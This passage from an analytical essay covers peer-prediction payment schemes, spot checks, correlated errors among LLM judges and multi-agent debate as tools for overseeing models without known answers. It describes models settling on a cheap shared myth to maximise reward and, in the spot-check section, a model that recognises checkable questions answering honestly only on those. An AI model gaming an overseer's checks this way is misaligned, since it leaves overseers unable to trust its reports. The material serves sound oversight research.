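
The result is worse if both models wrongly believe the website is right 90% of the time. If the site says "true" and the clue says "false", a model puts the odds that the claim is true at 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9 to 1. Its honest best guess is therefore the site's verdict, even when the clue disagrees. The two models share a prior and answer honestly, and their answers match 95% of the time, but they are right only half the time.

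### Coordination on cheap signals

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) raised this worry about students who grade one another's essays, in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Grading an essay carefully takes effort, but its length and grammatical errors are easy to see. If the students all grade by grammar, they will agree with one another and save themselves the work of grading carefully.

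Some mechanisms make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, but Gao and colleagues point out that the proofs assume each agent gets only one signal per object. They prove that with several signals, no mechanism can guarantee that honesty pays best unless it is given some known answers or the distribution of the signals. As with swapped labels, if students earn more for careful grades than for grammar scores in one class, they earn more for grammar scores in another class where the two patterns are exchanged. If careful grading also takes effort, there are always cases where every student prefers the grammar equilibrium.

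### Checking some of the answers

One reply is to check a random sample of answers. Gao and colleagues compare paying for the unchecked answers by peer prediction with paying a constant amount whatever the agent reports. They prove that the constant payment needs no more checks than peer prediction for every mechanism of this general kind they knew of.

In the drug example, suppose a checked answer earns 1 if it is right, so the clue earns 0.2 more than the myth on average, and working out the clue costs 0.02. If the overseer pays a constant amount for unchecked answers, working out the clue is worth the cost once she checks more than 10% of claims. If she pays for unchecked answers by correlated agreement instead, the myth earns 0.37 more than the clue on each of them, and she has to check about 68% of claims before both models earn more from honesty than from the myth.

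This comparison requires honesty to be the equilibrium with the highest reward under peer prediction. Peer prediction would need fewer checks if the overseer only required honesty to be one of several equilibria. Gao and colleagues report that a grading system combining spot checks with constant rewards worked well in a large class over three years. They also describe a design by de Alfaro and colleagues in which teachers check only the top layer of students. Each lower layer is rewarded for agreeing with the one above, so a few checks can support honesty throughout the class.

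Spot checks are harder to use on questions that people can't answer, because the overseer needs the checked questions to look like the others. If a model can recognise which questions she can check, it can analyse the data for those and repeat the website for the rest.

### Paying only for what the cheap signal leaves out

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, propose a way to pay agents for their answers without knowing the correct ones. They ask agents to report the signals that take little effort to get as well as the one that takes careful work, and pay for the information the careful signal adds. One of their examples asks which American state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida. An expert who knows this also knows that others will say Florida, so the mechanism can ask her for both answers.

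In the paper's worked example, evaluators judge an essay's length, writing and quality. An evaluator who judges only length and writing shares 0.9190 nats of information with a peer, and one who also judges quality shares 0.9305, about 1% more. But once the peer's length and writing signals are known, their quality signal shares 0.0115 nats with the thorough evaluator and 0.0041 with the other, so the thorough evaluator earns 2.8 times as much for the quality part. To make thorough work worthwhile at the lowest cost, the designer multiplies the quality part by about 424 and the writing part by 0.56.

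For the drug claims, this method would reward information about a peer's clue, given the myth that the peer reports. A model with only the myth would earn nothing for that part. A model with a clue would earn 0.019 bits, which the overseer could scale up to make the analysis worthwhile.

The method allows agents to have different priors when they work on many similar tasks. In place of a shared prior, Kong and Schoenebeck assume that better-informed agents know what less-informed ones believe. The designer must also know which signals take little effort to obtain, or have enough tasks to work this out from the reports. Errors that the models share in their careful work remain a problem. If both analyse the trial data with the same faulty method, their signals will match more often than the website can explain, and the mechanism will reward the extra matches.

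### Votes among models that share errors

The last section's figures on correlated errors show that real models share many mistakes, though less uniformly than in the myth example. Several recent studies show how these shared mistakes affect a vote.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges labeled the same items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were right on 290 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. If the nine chose the same wrong label on each of the 51, the panel was wrong in 15% of its unanimous verdicts. Many of these failures fit a pattern of judges choosing the label "contradiction" far too often.

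*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 12 providers on 305 four-option questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper doesn't explain how this figure treats questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic, so the true overlap may be lower.

A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, but that depends on what it is compared with. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of them. An overseer without known answers can't tell which model is best, so she would do considerably better by using the vote than by picking a model at random. Still, if the models had all had this average accuracy and made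 independent errors, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group collectively "knows" the answers. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Some shared errors have causes other than myths in the training data. Some of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models didn't have or a ruling issued after their training. Others had "both" or "none of the above" as the right answer, which models tended to avoid. The study also found that models of similar ability gave similar answers, whoever developed them. Part of this similarity is automatic, because two models that are right on most questions must agree on most of them.

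Repeated answers from one model can also be unanimous and wrong. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) sampled three answers to each of 300 questions that required combining several facts. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer three times on 127 questions and was right on 52% of them. Ministral 3 8B did so on 98 questions and was right on 74% of them. When all three answers differed, the vote was right less than 20% of the time, so agreement was evidence that an answer was correct, but far from conclusive.

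Shared errors also matter when one model judges another, because a judge may approve a mistake it would make itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) studied models as judges and annotators, and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, a stronger judge will catch more errors overall but may share more of those that remain.

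### Misconceptions that spread in discussion

Discussion can reinforce a shared error. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, analyse how this happens in multi-agent debate. Each model infers a "concept" θ behind the question, such as the correct explanation or a common misconception, and answers accordingly. The probability of its next answer z is proportional to

Σ_θ P(z | θ) P(x | θ) P(θ) Πⱼ P(zⱼ | θ),

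where x is the question and the zⱼ are the answers it has just read. The final product represents the influence of those answers.

For example, suppose a model starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the correct concept. It then reads four answers based on a myth and one based on the correct concept. If each answer is twice as likely under its own concept as under the other, the odds fall by a factor of eight, to 1 to 2. The model now favours the myth. If all four answers came from the same website, however, they should count as one piece of evidence, and the odds should stay at 4 to 1. (The numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper.)

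Estornell and Liu prove that average accuracy at the end of the discussion falls as more models share a misconception. They also prove that with many copies of one model, further rounds almost never change the concept the group favours. They argue that adding different models is unlikely to help if those models learned the misconception from similar data, but this argument relies on an assumption about training data that the theorems don't test.

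Their remedy is to pass on only the answers that differ most from one another. In the example, passing on one answer of each kind would keep the odds at 4 to 1. They prove that this makes a shared misconception less likely to win if at least half the models hold it. But the same rule would discard most of a correct majority's answers, and an overseer without known answers to check against can't tell whether the majority is correct.

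*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses models from physics to predict a related effect, in which a group of LLMs suddenly develops a collective bias once its members conform to one another strongly enough. The threshold depends on their initial bias and on how random their answers are. The change is more gradual in groups of different LLMs. The paper reports collective bias when LLMs recommended investments and when they judged other LLMs' answers.

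### Discussion among different models

*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that using different models consistently improves existing forms of multi-agent debate, and calls this a "universal antidote". *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) examines whether discussion makes such a group useful. The study tested 80 teams of three different small models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Each team debated for three rounds, and its final vote was compared with a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models.

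Debate was right 88.4% of the time and the independent vote was right 89.4% of the time. Differences between models did help groups recover from errors, as mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. But the independent vote gained at least as much from those differences. In 19 cases where a debating team of weak or middling models beat its best member by 10 points or more, debate beat that member by 13.5 points on average, and the vote beat it by 16.4.

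Team accuracy mostly followed the members' ability. Teams of strong models scored 93.7% and teams of weak ones 75.6%. This may also help explain why voting did worse in the Colombian study, where votes from models with accuracy as low as 58% counted as much as the best model's.

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, compared copies of one model, different models from one family, and models from different families on 50 questions of opinion. When told to challenge one another, members of mixed-family groups said they leaned towards disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% for copies. But in every type of group, members ended with the option they had started with in more than 92% of comparisons. The study shows that mixing models can increase stated disagreement without changing many positions, but it can't show whether the models should have changed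 them, because the questions have no correct answers.

### What diversity costs

More varied models may share fewer myths, but their priors may also differ more. In the drug example, two clues match 58% of the time, so repeating the myth earns a higher reward until diversity lowers the myth's match rate from 95% to below 58%. If the clues were right 90% of the time, they would match 82% of the time, and a drop to below 82% would be enough. The myth's match rate therefore has to fall furthest on hard questions, where each model's own evidence is weak.

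Differences in priors can also make models stop reporting their clues. Under the original peer-prediction mechanism with the quadratic rule, a model that shares the mechanism's prior and has a "false" clue gives a 0.42 probability that an honest peer will say "true". It reports "false" as long as that forecast stays below 0.5, so the forecast can rise by only 0.08 before the model changes its answer. A model with the same clue that thinks 75% of claims are true puts the probability at 0.525, so it says "true" instead. If both models report the myth, a model that recalls "false" gives "true" a probability of only 0.05, so its forecast can rise by 0.45. Honest reports of the clue would therefore break down under much smaller disagreements between priors than reports of the myth would.

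A varied pool is better suited to mechanisms that don't need a shared prior, such as correlated agreement. Even under those mechanisms, repeating the myth remains the equilibrium with the higher reward until the myth's match rate falls below 58%.

Ferreira and colleagues' results suggest that different models make some errors that a vote can cancel out, but the Colombian results show that models from 12 providers can still share most of their wrong answers. None of the studies discussed here measured how far the models' priors or peer forecasts diverged as the groups became more varied, so they don't show whether diversity removes shared errors faster than it undermines honest reporting.

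A researcher could test this with three pools: copies of one model, models from one family, and models from several developers. She would give each pool the same questions with known answers, then record how often two models gave the same wrong answer and how far their forecasts of each other's answers were from the mechanism's forecasts. The pools should have similar average accuracy, because otherwise a difference in ability could look like an effect of diversity.
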